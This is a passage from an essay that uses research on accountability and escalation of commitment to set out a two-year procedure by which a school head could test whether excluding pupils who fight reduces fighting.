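People may think more carefully if they know they will have to justify their conclusions. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Tetlock gave students evidence from a murder case in different orders. Students normally gave too much weight to whatever they read first, but those told beforehand that they would have to explain their verdict did not. Telling students only after they had read the evidence did not prevent the error.

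Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability makes people think more self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, people must learn that they will have to answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also be one they expect to care about accuracy and about how they reached the decision. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it.

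The timing is a problem for the head, who has defended exclusion for two years. In 1989 Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger found that when people who had already committed themselves to an opinion were held accountable, they thought up more ways to justify it. If the governors ask her to explain the 40 fights, she will probably arrive with a better defence of the policy. They would do better to tell her now that they will ask how she interpreted the next set of figures.

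Judging people by how they decide can also make it easier for them to abandon a failing course of action. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) tested several ways to reduce escalation of commitment in a business exercise. People put less into a failing product when they expected others to evaluate their decision process, and also when they had set a minimum target below which they would change policy. Later researchers have had trouble reproducing escalation itself, so we can't be sure how much these remedies would help.

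Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a long forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those who had to answer for the accuracy of their forecasts were more accurate than those who had to answer for how they made them, and the gap grew over time. But those forecasters got many clear results, while the head gets one ambiguous figure a year. So it makes sense for the governors to judge her forecasts on their accuracy and her decision about the policy on how she reached it. Neither kind of accountability is a way to change her view of what is just.

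### A procedure for the next two years

The head can arrange the next two years so that she learns more from them than from the last two. Nobody seems to have tested the procedure below as a whole.

She should first write down separately how sure she is that exclusion is right and that it reduces fighting. She should also note whether she would keep the policy if it made no difference to the number of fights. The death penalty study suggests that people's views on whether a policy is right and whether it works can change independently. There is no direct evidence that writing the answers down makes people more willing to accept a bad result, but it would make it harder for her to convince herself later that the policy was always about justice.

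Next she should choose how many fights would count as failure. This step has the most direct support, from Simonson and Staw's experiment. Suppose there would be about 40 fights a year without the policy, and she predicts that exclusion will cut them to 30. She might call anything over 35 a failure, but the number of fights varies by chance. If fights happen independently, she would see more than 35 in about one year in six even if her prediction were right, and 35 or fewer in about one year in four even if the policy did nothing. Counting both years together, with a limit of 70, lowers those chances to about one in eleven and one in seven. Real fights often set off others, so the true chances of a misleading result are somewhat higher.

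Someone also needs to check that staff apply the rule. A teacher from another school could pick 20 fights a term from the corridor camera footage and check whether staff logged each one and whether it led to an exclusion. If staff are letting boys off, the head should deal with it that term rather than keep it to explain bad figures later. Checking matters because, in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, bad figures were much stronger evidence against the school's rule once inspectors had confirmed that staff applied it.

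She should then list the excuses she will accept and when each one counts. For example, she might set the result aside if staff applied the rule in fewer than 90% of the fights checked, or if the school took in 100 extra pupils. Each excuse must apply to good results too. If she would excuse 90 fights because of building works, she must also doubt a fall to 50 during building works. She can rerun a spoiled test once, but if the second is spoiled too, she should stop telling parents that exclusion works, because she will have had four more years to find out whether it does. The research on offering people other ways to respond gives this step some indirect support, but the specific limits are based only on common sense.

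Finally, before the first term starts, she should give all this to the governors and ask them to choose someone to question her about the figures. It should be someone whose opinion of exclusion she doesn't know. Research on accountability supports this, though most of it used laboratory tasks. She could also tell parents that the school is testing whether exclusion reduces fighting. People judge leaders more harshly for abandoning a moral position than a practical one, so this should make it easier for her to change course, but that is an inference from studies of other leaders.

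If there have been 62 fights after two years and the checks were satisfactory, the head has decent evidence that exclusion works, and her critics should take it as seriously as they would have taken a failure. If there have been 78, her forecast has failed by her own standard. If she wrote at the start that exclusion was worth it only if it reduced fighting, she should drop it. If she wrote that it was just either way, she can keep it, provided the harm to excluded pupils isn't bad enough to change her mind. She would then have to tell parents that the school excludes pupils who fight because it considers this fair, and that it has not reduced fighting.
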